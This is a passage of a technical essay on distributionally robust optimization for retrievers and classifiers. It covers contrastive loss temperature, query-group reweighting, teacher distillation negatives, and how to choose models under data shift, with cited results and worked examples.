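so the temperature becomes something to solve for. Using the variance approximation, the best value is about $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)/(2\rho)}$. Substituting it back gives $\bar s+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(s)}$, which is the earlier KL formula for a fixed model, with negatives in place of examples.

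A single temperature for all queries therefore implies a different radius for each, larger where the scores are more spread out. Qiu and colleagues instead fix the radius and learn a separate temperature for every image and caption in the training data. They trained on about 2.85 million image-caption pairs and tested on Flickr30K, a separate set of captioned photographs. The right caption came first for 60.2% of images, compared with 57.2% for a similar method with one temperature. The right image came first for 44.4% of captions, compared with 43.3%. However, accuracy at classifying CIFAR-10 pictures without further training fell from 61.1% to 58.9%. *To Cool or not to Cool?* (2024) extends the idea with a network that predicts the temperature for each example.

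This DRO problem covers a change in the negatives. Usually only one or two documents per query are labelled relevant in the training data, so a randomly chosen "negative" may be relevant too. Suppose the document with a score of 0.8 is relevant. The correct distribution of negatives is then uniform over the other three documents, and its KL divergence from the uniform distribution over the original four is $\ln(4/3)\approx0.29$. If the ball's radius is at least that large, the robust objective bounds the loss on the correct negatives.

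Training can still do harm despite the bound. At a temperature of 0.1, 98% of the weight falls on the mislabelled document, and training pushes that document away from the query. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the contrastive loss can overemphasise the hardest negatives and is sensitive to outliers. They reduce the problem by multiplying the weights by a bell-shaped curve. In a test of sentence similarity with BERT, this raised the correlation with human judgements only from 76.8 to 77.0.

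The two groups' advice on temperature also conflicts. Wu and colleagues found that the best temperature on CIFAR-10 fell as the share of false negatives rose, which they explain by saying that more false negatives require a larger ball. Qiu and colleagues argue that an image with common content, which has many false negatives, needs a higher temperature so that training does not push similar items apart. The first experiment changed the share of false negatives for the whole dataset, while the second method adjusts the temperature for each item, so both could be right in their own setting. But the DRO interpretation alone does not tell a developer whether to raise or lower the temperature.

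### Even scores within a query, uneven losses across queries

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists contrastive learning among the applications of DRO, with negatives as the uncertain distribution. The uncertainty set does not contain new queries, so this does not show that a contrastively trained retriever is robust to them.

Suppose a retriever scores every negative for two queries at 0.4, and scores the relevant document at 0.9 for the first query and 0.3 for the second. Leaving out the constant, its losses are −0.5 and 0.1. Another retriever gives the negatives the same scores but scores the relevant document at 0.6 for both queries, so both losses are −0.2. The two retrievers have the same average loss, and the variance of the negatives' scores within each query is zero for both, so contrastive training does not favour either one. If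 queries like the second become more common, the first retriever's average loss rises, while the other's stays at −0.2.

The outer average in contrastive training gives every training query equal weight, as in ERM. DRRho-CLIP, described earlier, has the same structure. To protect against a change in the mix of queries, a method has to reweight the queries themselves.

### Reweighting groups of queries

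In COCO-DR, Yu and colleagues sort the MS MARCO training queries into 50 clusters by the similarity of their vectors, and weight each cluster by the product of two factors. The first is proportional to the fourth root of the cluster's loss, so 16 times the loss doubles this factor. The second is larger for clusters whose gradients point in a similar direction to those of other clusters, because learning from them also helps with the others. This weighting is less extreme than that of group DRO, which can put nearly all its weight on the cluster with the highest loss.

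A separate step, before training on MS MARCO, deals with the shift in documents. The model learns from the target collections, without queries or labels, to give similar vectors to two passages from the same document. The experiments separate the effects of the two steps.

| Average on BEIR | Smaller model (110 million parameters) | Larger model (335 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 44.0 | 46.0 |
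| Reweighted queries only | 44.7 | 46.3 |
| Target documents only | 45.7 | 47.8 |
| Both | 46.2 | 48.4 |

Reweighting added 0.3 to 0.7 points, and learning from the target documents added 1.5 to 2.1. The second gain is unsurprisingly larger, since that method uses real data from the target, while reweighting relies on a guess about which queries will become more common.

Some evidence suggests that the guess was useful. For each BEIR dataset, Yu and colleagues found the most similar clusters of MS MARCO queries. Reweighting reduced the training loss on these clusters for 12 of the 18 datasets, and larger reductions tended to go with larger gains on the dataset itself. For example, the query "how long can the coronavirus live outside the body" resembles an MS MARCO query about hepatitis C, and results improved for both queries. The benefit shrank when there were too many clusters, which they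 attribute to small clusters that resemble none of the targets. They also concede that no theory connects robustness on rare source queries with better results on new tasks.

In *Enhancing Dense Retrievers' Robustness with Group-level Reweighting*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply group DRO itself to a larger and messier dataset. They train on 13.8 million links from web pages, treating each link's text as the query and the page it leads to as the relevant document. They sort the pages into about 500 groups and raise the weights of groups with high losses, correcting for group size.

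Adding reweighting to the same training raised the BEIR average from 39.5 to 40.6 and the score on MS MARCO, which was also new to the model at this stage, from 26.2 to 27.4. Most of the gain remained after further training on MS MARCO. The BEIR average stayed between 40.0 and 40.7 with anywhere from 50 to 15,000 groups.

With reweighting, scores rose on 13 of the 18 datasets and fell on 5. The largest gain was on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, where the score rose from 28.8 to 34.5. Scores fell from 72.2 to 69.3 on TREC-COVID and from 85.6 to 83.4 on Quora, a duplicate-question dataset, although both remained among the highest. The standard deviation across datasets fell from 20.1 to 18.9 points, so the retriever's performance became slightly more even as well as slightly better.

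Noisy data could easily have undermined this, since a link with meaningless text has a high loss that no training can reduce. Han and colleagues therefore kept only the best quarter of link texts, as scored by a separate quality model. They then checked whether the heavily weighted groups were useful for training, and evidently they were. A retriever trained on 500,000 pairs from the 30 groups with the highest weights averaged 38.5 on BEIR, compared with 37.0 for random pairs and 34.7 for pairs from the 30 lowest-weighted groups.

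### Why raw losses mislead across tasks

Retrievers built on large language models train on many datasets at once, and group DRO could in principle decide how much of each to use. *Task-level Distributionally Robust Optimization for Large Language Model-based Dense Retrieval* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows why group DRO fails at this if it compares raw losses. After 1,000 steps of training with equal sampling, a small retriever had a loss of 3.93 on Yahoo Answers, 1.33 on MS MARCO and 0.69 on DuReader, a Chinese search dataset.

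Because the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, these figures correspond to typical probabilities of 2%, 26% and 50% for the right document. These probabilities depend on the number of negatives, their similarity to the right document and how often several documents would do equally well. A forum question may have many acceptable answers, so part of the Yahoo loss probably cannot be removed.

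Group DRO would nevertheless treat Yahoo as the neglected group. Suppose the three datasets start with equal weights and each update multiplies a dataset's weight by $e^{0.02\times\text{loss}}$, using that dataset's loss. If the losses didn't change between updates, Yahoo would have over 99% of the weight after 100 updates.

The correction uses a reference model, trained beforehand with equal sampling. Each dataset's weight then grows according to

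$$M_g=\frac{\text{average loss of the model being trained on dataset }g}{\text{average loss of the reference model on dataset }g}.$$

If the new model's losses were 4.12 on Yahoo and 0.83 on DuReader, and the reference's were 3.93 and 0.69, the ratios would be 1.05 and 1.20. DuReader would gain weight, because the new model is relatively further behind the reference there. Subtracting the reference's loss, as several methods described earlier do, would give 0.19 and 0.14 and still favour Yahoo, because subtraction removes differences in level between datasets but not differences in scale.

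Ma and colleagues learn the weights with a small model and then use them as sampling rates when training larger ones. For a retriever with half a billion parameters, they compare three ways of setting these weights.

| Basis for the weights | BEIR | MIRACL |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 47.5 | 45.8 |
| Raw loss | 47.2 | 47.0 |
| Loss minus reference loss | 47.5 | 45.3 |
| Loss divided by reference loss | 48.3 | 49.1 |

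MIRACL tests search in 18 languages. The gain there is larger, but it is weak evidence about distribution shift, because MIRACL's own training set was one of the 25 training datasets and received one of the highest weights. On BEIR, the average gain across six models was only 0.4 points. Simply dropping the 30% of datasets with the lowest weights gained 0.8 points. For the two strongest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, neither approach gained more than 0.2 points on BEIR.

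### Teachers and the choice of documents

Retrievers can also learn from a teacher model, usually a cross-encoder, which reads the query and the document together. A cross-encoder is more accurate than a dense retriever but too slow to search millions of documents. The developer has to choose which documents the teacher scores and how the retriever learns from the scores.

Parry, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2025) varied these choices separately in *Disentangling Locality and Entropy in Ranking Distillation*. They either sampled negatives at random or took them from the results of BM25, the teacher or a collection of twelve models. The students learned either from human labels, with a contrastive loss, or from the teacher's scores. The table gives results for dense retrievers, with KL divergence as the distillation loss. TREC 2019 is a set of queries for the MS MARCO passages, so it represents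 the source distribution.

| Source of negatives | Human labels: TREC 2019 | Human labels: BEIR | Teacher: TREC 2019 | Teacher: BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.6 | 45.9 | 57.1 | 44.7 |
| BM25 | 64.2 | 46.2 | 65.5 | 46.6 |
| Teacher | 63.4 | 45.6 | 66.0 | 46.7 |
| Twelve models | 65.8 | 45.9 | 66.0 | 48.5 |

With human labels, harder negatives improved the source score by up to 11 points but left the BEIR score almost unchanged. Teacher scores helped on BEIR except when the negatives were random. Negatives from the twelve models produced the best dense retriever on BEIR, but when the student was a cross-encoder, its BEIR score was 46.3 with these negatives and 50.4 with BM25 negatives. Parry and colleagues found that no compute-intensive way of choosing negatives reliably improved both source and target scores.

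They also prove a bound on how often a student ranks two documents in the wrong order. The bound grows with the teacher's uncertainty about the order of pairs and with how widely the candidate documents are spread. A sampling method that makes some documents much rarer than they are in reality increases the error by the square root of the largest density ratio.

To study the teacher's uncertainty, they selected training queries by the entropy of the teacher's scores, which is high when the teacher gives many documents similar scores. Training a cross-encoder on the middle half of queries by entropy raised its TREC 2019 score from 68.1 to 72.3 but lowered its score on the target, BEIR, from 47.2 to 46.5. Training on the lowest and highest quarters instead lowered the BEIR score to 35.7.

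### A wider spread of teacher scores

Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Negatives*, studied the spread of the teacher's scores across the negatives for one query. For each MS MARCO query they collected 200 negatives, half from the top results of a strong retriever and half at random. They scored these with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The student then trained on eight of the negatives, chosen in one of six ways. "Stratified" selection takes documents at evenly spaced positions in the teacher's ranking, from the lowest score to the highest.

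The table shows the results for a BERT student trained with KL divergence. The standard deviations do not include the relevant document.

| Choice of eight negatives | Standard deviation of teacher scores | Entropy of teacher scores | TREC 2019 | BEIR (13 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | 0.359 | 1.52 | 48.2 | 31.4 |
| Random | 0.295 | 1.27 | 45.8 | 28.9 |
| Around the median | 0.139 | 0.90 | 41.2 | 21.5 |
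| Retriever's top results | 0.063 | 0.58 | 38.1 | 21.7 |
| Teacher's top results | 0.035 | 0.20 | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| Teacher's bottom results | 0.015 | 0.00 | 28.3 | 20.8 |

Entropy here measures how evenly the eight scores fill the range, which is not what Parry and colleagues measured. Selections with more spread generally gave better students on both source and target. Stratified selection was best or tied for best on BEIR in five of the six combinations of three students and two losses. The exception was a smaller student, DistilBERT, trained to match the differences between the teacher's scores. It reached 33.8 with negatives from around the median and 32.4 with stratified ones.

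Spread among the negatives explains only part of the result. When students learned score differences, the teacher's bottom results gave better BEIR scores than either set of top results for all three students, even though the bottom results had the least spread. These negatives score far below the relevant document, so the student learns to separate the two. If every negative scores nearly as high as the relevant document, a student can come close to matching the teacher by giving all documents the same score. One student trained on such negatives scored only 4.3 on TREC 2019, compared with 58.0 under stratified selection.

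The experiment also changes which documents the student sees, so it cannot separate the effect of variance from the effect of covering easy and difficult cases. It also does not show less degradation under shift, because the average advantage of stratified over random selection across the six combinations was no larger on BEIR (2.0 points) than on TREC 2019 (2.3 points).

### Noise and information in the same variance

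Earlier, soft labels helped by reducing the variance of the training signal. Here, more variance in the signal helps. The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the variance. For a teacher's score $t$ on a document $d$ and query $x$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(t)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[t\mid x,d]\big)}_{\text{differences between documents}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(t\mid x,d)\big]}_{\text{noise on the same document}}.$$

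Soft labels reduce the second part. Stratified selection increases the first, which is what the student is supposed to learn.

Suppose the teacher's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is a variance of 0.0009. Among the teacher's top results, the total variance is about 0.0012, so roughly three quarters of it would be noise. Under stratified selection, the total variance is about 0.13, and noise would make up less than 1% of it.

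Similarly, in the energy example in the section on training runs, either less noise in the measured energy use or a wider range of temperatures would have helped the model learn the effect of temperature.

The contrastive loss penalises spread in the negatives' scores because its labels treat all negatives as equally irrelevant, so any difference between their scores counts as an error. A good teacher's scores distinguish negatives that are nearly relevant from those unrelated to the query, and a student that gave all negatives the same score would lose this information.

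## Choosing a classifier or retriever for changing data

Developers usually choose between trained models by comparing their average scores on held-out data. They can also use the losses on individual examples to work out how large a shift would have to be to change the choice and, if each example has a group and a date, which shifts would change it.

All of this needs only one table, with a row for each held-out example, preferably from the most recent period. Each row records the example's group, its date and every candidate model's loss on it. For classifiers, log loss after recalibration or the average error within each group can be used instead of 0-1 loss. The standard deviation of 0-1 loss is determined by the error rate, so it adds no information.

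### Two retrievers

Suppose retriever V (for variable) has a mean nDCG of 0.52 across queries with a standard deviation of 0.35, and retriever S (for steady) has a mean of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.28. Taking 1 − nDCG as the loss, the bound for a fixed model gives worst cases at root chi-square $s$ of

$$0.48+0.35\,s\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.50+0.28\,s.$$

The worst cases for V and S cross at $s=0.02/0.07\approx 0.29$, where both are 0.58. If a query type that makes up 10% of the traffic doubles its share, $s$ is 0.33, and the worst cases are 0.597 for V and 0.593 for S. S is therefore slightly safer on this criterion.

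The actual result depends on how well each retriever handles the query type that becomes more common. The table gives nDCG for two possible types, each of which doubles from 10% to 20% of queries.

| Type that doubles | V on this type | S on this type | V overall, afterwards | S overall, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product codes | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.512 | 0.489 |
| Long questions | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.490 | 0.494 |

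Both shifts have the same chi-square size, but S overtakes V only when long questions become more common. Product codes are harder than average for both retrievers, and harder still for S, so V's lead grows when their share rises. If S leads by $a$ on the growing type and V leads by $b$ on all other queries, S moves ahead overall once the type's share exceeds $b/(a+b)$, which is 18% for long questions. For a doubling from 10% to 20% to put S ahead, S has to lead by more than 0.16 on the growing type.

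When nobody knows which type will grow, the developer can use the standard deviation of the difference between the two losses. If the losses have a correlation of 0.8, this standard deviation is 0.21, and no shift with a root chi-square below $0.02/0.21\approx 0.095$ can reverse the ranking. A group that grows from 10% to 12.9% produces a shift of about that size. Under random shifts, S would overtake V about 3% of the time with $\delta=0.05$ and about 17% of the time with $\delta=0.10$.

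The average loss on the worst tenth of queries can't separate two retrievers if each finds nothing relevant for at least a tenth of the queries, because it is 1 for both. The developer then has to compare them on a larger fraction. With many candidates, plotting mean loss against standard deviation also helps, as Gotoh and colleagues do for decisions in general. A model that is worse than another on both measures has a higher worst-case loss at every small radius, although it could still have a lower loss under a particular shift.

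### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Both retrievers answered the same 1,000 test queries, so the standard error of V's 0.02 lead should come from the per-query differences. Their standard deviation is 0.21, which gives a standard error of $0.21/\sqrt{1000}=0.0066$ and a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.033. Treating the two means as independent, with standard errors of 0.011 for V and 0.009 for S, would give 0.02 ± 0.028, which includes zero. An unpaired comparison would need about 4.6 times as many queries to match the paired precision.

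The crossing point is much less certain than the lead. Even if we knew both standard deviations exactly, a lead between 0.007 and 0.033 would put the crossing at a root chi-square between 0.10 and 0.47. For a group that starts at 10%, that means growth to between 13% and 24%. An expected shift of 0.33 is therefore not enough reason to choose S merely because it exceeds the estimated crossing of 0.29.

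Bootstrapping gives intervals for quantities without a simple formula, such as the crossing point or the worst group's loss. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) draws 1,000 resamples of a medical test set and compares the models on each one. It identifies the worst group again in every resample. It also pools the results of five versions of each model, so the intervals include some of the variation between versions of a model as well as between patients.

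The worst group's measured loss tends to be too high, because the highest of several noisy averages is likely to be one that sampling error has raised. Suppose V does equally well on ten query types, with 100 test queries for each. Each average has a standard error of 0.035, and the highest of the ten will typically exceed the true value by about 0.05. Bootstrapping does not remove this bias. The developer can instead identify the worst group on one half of the data and measure its loss on the other half.

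Breaking the paired differences down by month shows how stable the lead has been so far. With 1,000 queries a month, sampling error alone gives the monthly lead a standard deviation of 0.007, so only larger changes suggest drift.

### Searching for the worst subpopulation

Named groups may miss the part of the data on which a model fails. Averaging the highest individual losses may miss it too, because many of those losses may be due to noise. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong give an example in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, with a noisy majority and a noise-free minority that follows a different pattern. The highest individual losses come mostly from the majority. Averaging out the noise at each input before looking for the highest expected losses finds the minority.

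Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, build an evaluation method on this idea. The developer names the variables $W$ that may change and the variables $Z$ whose distribution must stay fixed. For a hospital, $W$ might be whether a doctor orders a blood test, and $Z$ the patient's age and illness. The method then looks for the fraction $\alpha$ of the data with the highest expected loss:

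$$\sup_{0\le h\le 1}\ \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big]\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[h(W,Z)\mid Z]=\alpha.$$

Here $\mu(W,Z)$ is the expected loss given $W$ and $Z$, and $h$ is the probability of including an example. The constraint takes the same fraction from every kind of patient, so the worst case can't consist simply of older or sicker people.

To estimate this risk, the method divides the data into parts and holds out each one in turn. On the other parts, it trains a model to predict the loss from $W$ and $Z$, and estimates a cutoff for each value of $Z$. On the held-out part, it selects the examples whose predicted loss is above the cutoff and uses their actual losses to correct errors in the predictions. The resulting estimate has a standard confidence interval, but its estimated variance grows as $1/\alpha^2$, so small subpopulations need a lot of data.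 The loss-predicting model may also smooth over small pockets of high loss, which makes the estimated worst-case risk too low.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They evaluated the model on 10,000 patients at a hospital that ordered a certain lab test for 11% of patients. A second hospital had similar patients but ordered the test for 23%. The testing rate was also 23% among the 39% of patients at the first hospital on whom the model was expected to do worst, and its estimated accuracy on them was about the same as its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and other real shifts may not come so close to the worst case. They also compared this model with one trained to withstand changes in test ordering. The robust model's advantage grew as the subpopulations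 shrank, and was significant at a tenth of the data or less.

Accuracy is a risky basis for such a comparison because it can make a useless model look perfectly stable. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be 97.9% accurate. Since the method holds illness fixed, that accuracy would not fall in the worst case, however small the subpopulation.

The worst case can also be implausible. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives the example of a hospital that always tests healthy patients and never tests sick ones. The paper instead limits the shift to changes in a few chosen parameters, which gives the developer more control over what counts as plausible.

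### How large a shift a model can tolerate

Few developers can say how large a shift to expect, but many can say what loss would be unacceptable. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) therefore proposes finding the smallest subpopulation size at which a model still meets a given loss limit. Models F and G from earlier have the same mean and variance, but with a limit of 0.60, F meets it on every subpopulation that makes up at least a third of the data, while G meets it on subpopulations of any size.

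Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a model's stability as the smallest KL divergence that pushes its risk up to a limit $y$:

$$I_y=\inf_Q\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P):R_Q\ge y\}=\sup_{\lambda}\big\{\lambda y-\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]\big\}.$$

The right-hand form needs a search over only one number, $\lambda$. The worst shift multiplies each example's frequency by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda\ell}$. For limits close to the current risk, inverting the KL formula for a fixed model gives

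$$I_y\approx\frac{(y-R_P)^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

A model is therefore more stable if its average loss is further below the limit or its loss varies less. For a limit of 0.60, S is more stable, with an approximate stability of 0.064 compared with 0.059 for V. For a limit of 0.55, V is more stable, with 0.020 compared with 0.016 for S. The order changes at a limit of 0.58, the loss at which the two worst cases crossed.

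Stability is hard to estimate when the limit is high, because it then depends on rare, high losses. For losses with tails like those of a gamma distribution, Namkoong and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$ only up to a limit of about twice the average loss. At four times the average, it shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

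They tried the measure on a national health survey, where classifiers predicted which low-income people had seen a doctor in the past two weeks. The classifiers were trained on 2015 data, and the limit on their error rate was 44%. The shifts could change the distribution of a few core variables, such as employment and health status, but not the average error among people with the same values of those variables.

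| Model | Error in 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.71 |

LightGBM had the lowest error in 2015, but its performance declined substantially through 2018, while the random forest and logistic regression held steady. LightGBM had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health professionals, a feature whose distribution changed. The stability measure correctly identified LightGBM in advance as the vulnerable model. However, the random forest's stability was much closer to LightGBM's than to that of logistic regression, even though its performance held up about as well as logistic regression's. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

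The researchers also compared rules for scheduling jobs in a simulated queue. A neural network's average cost was about 2% lower than a simple rule's under the conditions it was trained for, but the simple rule's performance was more stable when the arrival and service rates changed.

### Risk relative to a baseline

Search engineers often care less about a low score than about a score lower than the existing system's. URisk is a measure for this situation. If $d_q$ is the new retriever's score on query $q$ minus the baseline's, and $n$ is the number of queries, then

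$$\mathrm{URisk}=\frac1n\Big[\sum_{d_q>0}d_q+(1+c)\sum_{d_q<0}d_q\Big].$$

With $c=0$ this is the average improvement, and a higher $c$ penalises losses to the baseline more.

Suppose V beats BM25 by 0.20 on 60% of queries and trails it by 0.15 on the rest, while S beats it by 0.08 on 60% and trails it by 0.02 on the rest. V has the higher average improvement, 0.06 against 0.04, but at $c=1$ its URisk is 0 and S's is 0.032, so S scores higher. A query that is equally hard for BM25 and the new retriever adds nothing to URisk, much as subtracting a reference model's loss cancels shared difficulty in training. But if such queries become more common, users will get worse results.

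GeoRisk avoids depending on a single baseline by comparing a retriever with a whole collection of systems. It first predicts the retriever's score on each query, $e_q$, from its overall mean $\bar x$ and the query's average score across all systems. The departures from these predictions, $z_q=(x_q-e_q)/\sqrt{e_q}$, then replace the differences $d_q$:

$$\mathrm{GeoRisk}=\sqrt{\bar x\;\Phi\Big(\frac1n\Big[\sum_{z_q>0}z_q+(1+c)\sum_{z_q<0}z_q\Big]\Big)},$$

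where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The factor $\bar x$ stops a retriever from scoring well merely by being evenly bad. Adding or removing a system from the collection can change every retriever's GeoRisk.

### Models on data that age

LongEval is an annual competition that tests search systems on successive snapshots of the same collection. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the French search engine Qwant. The table gives nDCG@10 for five of the systems.

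| System | March 2023 | May 2023 | August 2023 | Fall, March to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACOON, best run | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 | 33% |
| Baseline that boosts previously relevant documents | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 | 29% |
| RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 | 22% |
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 | 10% |
| BM25 adjusted for time-related queries | 0.216 | 0.229 | 0.203 | 6% |

Systems that declined more slowly usually scored lower in both March and August. Among the three leaders, though, RISE declined the most slowly and had overtaken the other two by August. Those two relied on relevance information from earlier months, which may have gone out of date, while RISE used titles and web addresses. Choosing the March leader would have given an August score 0.013 below that of the best system, compared with 0.178 below for the slowest decliner in the table. Across all systems, the rank correlation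 between March and August was 0.89.

Rankings are not always as stable as they were from March to August. In the same year's test on scientific papers, the rank correlation between two snapshots only weeks apart was 0.50. The systems that tied for first on the first snapshot scored 0.161 there and about 0.22 on the second, where a different system scored 0.292. The first snapshot had only 99 test queries, so part of the change may be sampling error.

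LongEval's 2026 edition focuses on scholarly search, according to CLEF, the conference that hosts it. In *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*, Wu and Yang (2026) give official scores for two baselines and their own systems over nine months of 2025.

| System | March–May | June–August | September–November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, titles and abstracts | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.140 | 48.1% |
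| Dense retriever, titles and abstracts | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.125 | 45.2% |
| BM25, full text | 0.275 | 0.239 | 0.153 | 44.5% |
| BM25, full text, adjusted for publication date | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 | 36.8% |

Here the system with the slowest decline was also the best throughout, and the ranking of the systems never changed. The dense retriever declined less than the BM25 baseline but always scored lower. Adjusting for publication date is easy to get wrong. In Wu and Yang's development tests, one version of the adjustment cut full-text BM25's score from 0.330 to 0.009.

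For classifiers, the Wild-Time benchmark collects tasks whose data change over the years, including image classification and predictions about intensive-care patients. Jeong and colleagues tested RIDER on its school portraits. Without RIDER's weights, group DRO was less accurate than ordinary training on the later portraits, but we can't tell which method's accuracy declined more slowly because the comparison covers only the later period.

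In these comparisons, slower decline led to better later performance mainly when models started with similar performance, as with LightGBM and its rivals or the leading Qwant systems. None of the LongEval comparisons relates decline to the variance of a system's scores across queries, so they are evidence about stability in general but not about loss variance.

### When badly served users leave

The shift can also depend on the model, as in the setting that Tatsunori Hashimoto and co-authors call repeated loss minimisation. Users who get poor results are more likely to leave, the developer retrains on those who remain, and the new model performs even worse for the group that is leaving.

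A small example shows how this builds up. A service has 60 users who want the answer 0 and 40 who want the answer 1, and it gives everyone the same number. Under squared error, ERM chooses the average, 0.4, so the majority's loss is 0.16 and the minority's is 0.36. Suppose that in each period, the fraction of each group that leaves equals the group's loss, and 12 new users join each group. After ten rounds of retraining, the minority's share has fallen from 40% to 11% and its loss has risen to 0.78. But the average loss has fallen from 0.24 to 0.10 and the total number of users has grown from 100 to 141, so a developer who watched only those two figures would see steady improvement.

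Minimising the average loss on the worst 40% of users gives the answer 0.5 instead. Both groups then have a loss of 0.25, and after ten rounds they are almost equal in size. This training needs no group labels. Hashimoto and co-authors also train without them, using DRO with a chi-square ball large enough to include every group above a minimum size. The protection lasts only if the worst-case loss is low enough to keep each group above that size. A drawback of equal treatment here is that the service ends up with only 96 users.

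When users can leave, the held-out data contain only those who stayed, so the developer should compare how many users leave at each level of loss and, where possible, count users by group.

### Lower variance, lower mean or retraining

The lower-variance model is the better choice when its mean loss is close to the leading model's and the examples on which it does better are likely to become more common. Long questions in the retriever example meet both conditions. It can also be the better choice without a predictable shift, if exceeding some loss limit would be much worse than a slightly higher average loss. That limit has to be above the loss at which the two models' worst cases are equal, which is 0.58 for V and S.

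Otherwise, the model with the lower mean loss is usually the better choice. Random shifts do not change a fixed model's expected risk, and a systematic shift towards examples on which this model also outperforms the other increases its advantage. If the paired confidence interval for the difference in mean loss includes zero, the choice matters little on average, and it is reasonable to pick the more stable model.

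Retraining matters more when all candidates fail in the same way. Duan and colleagues tested two classifiers, and after the retailer's promotion each one's AUROC fell by far more than the difference between them, so choosing the better one would have helped little. The researchers eventually redesigned the model and kept updating it as new data arrived. But it takes a year to learn whether a customer has left, so when they built the original model in September 2013, they had no complete outcomes for customers who had joined since the promotion began in October 2012. Where labels take this long, a developer might retrain on an earlier signal, such as whether customers return within 90 days.

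For retrievers, refreshing the index and retraining the model are separate decisions. Wu and Yang propose refreshing the index when documents arrive at more than three times the usual rate, or when at least 80% of the indexed documents are old and the live collection has outgrown the index by 3%. Under this rule, the index would be refreshed eight times over the nine months. They could not test whether these updates would improve results because, for every training query, the newest relevant document with a known date was already in the collection before March. A fresher index would mostly have added irrelevant documents for these queries.
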